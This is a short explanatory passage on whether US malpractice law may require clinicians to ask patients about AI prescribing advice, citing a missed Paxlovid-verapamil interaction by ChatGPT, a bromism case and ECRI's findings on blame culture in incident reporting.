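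Etkin and Joralemon (2026), in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*, argue that US malpractice law may require clinicians to find out whether patients have taken prescribing advice from AI. One example of bad advice comes from a test in which ChatGPT reported no interaction between Paxlovid, a Covid drug, and verapamil, a heart drug, although the combination is dangerous. Asking patients at admission would not catch every case. The man with bromism first told the hospital that he took nothing. Staff would also have to pass on what they learned, but ECRI reports that a culture of blame already discourages healthcare workers from reporting incidents.
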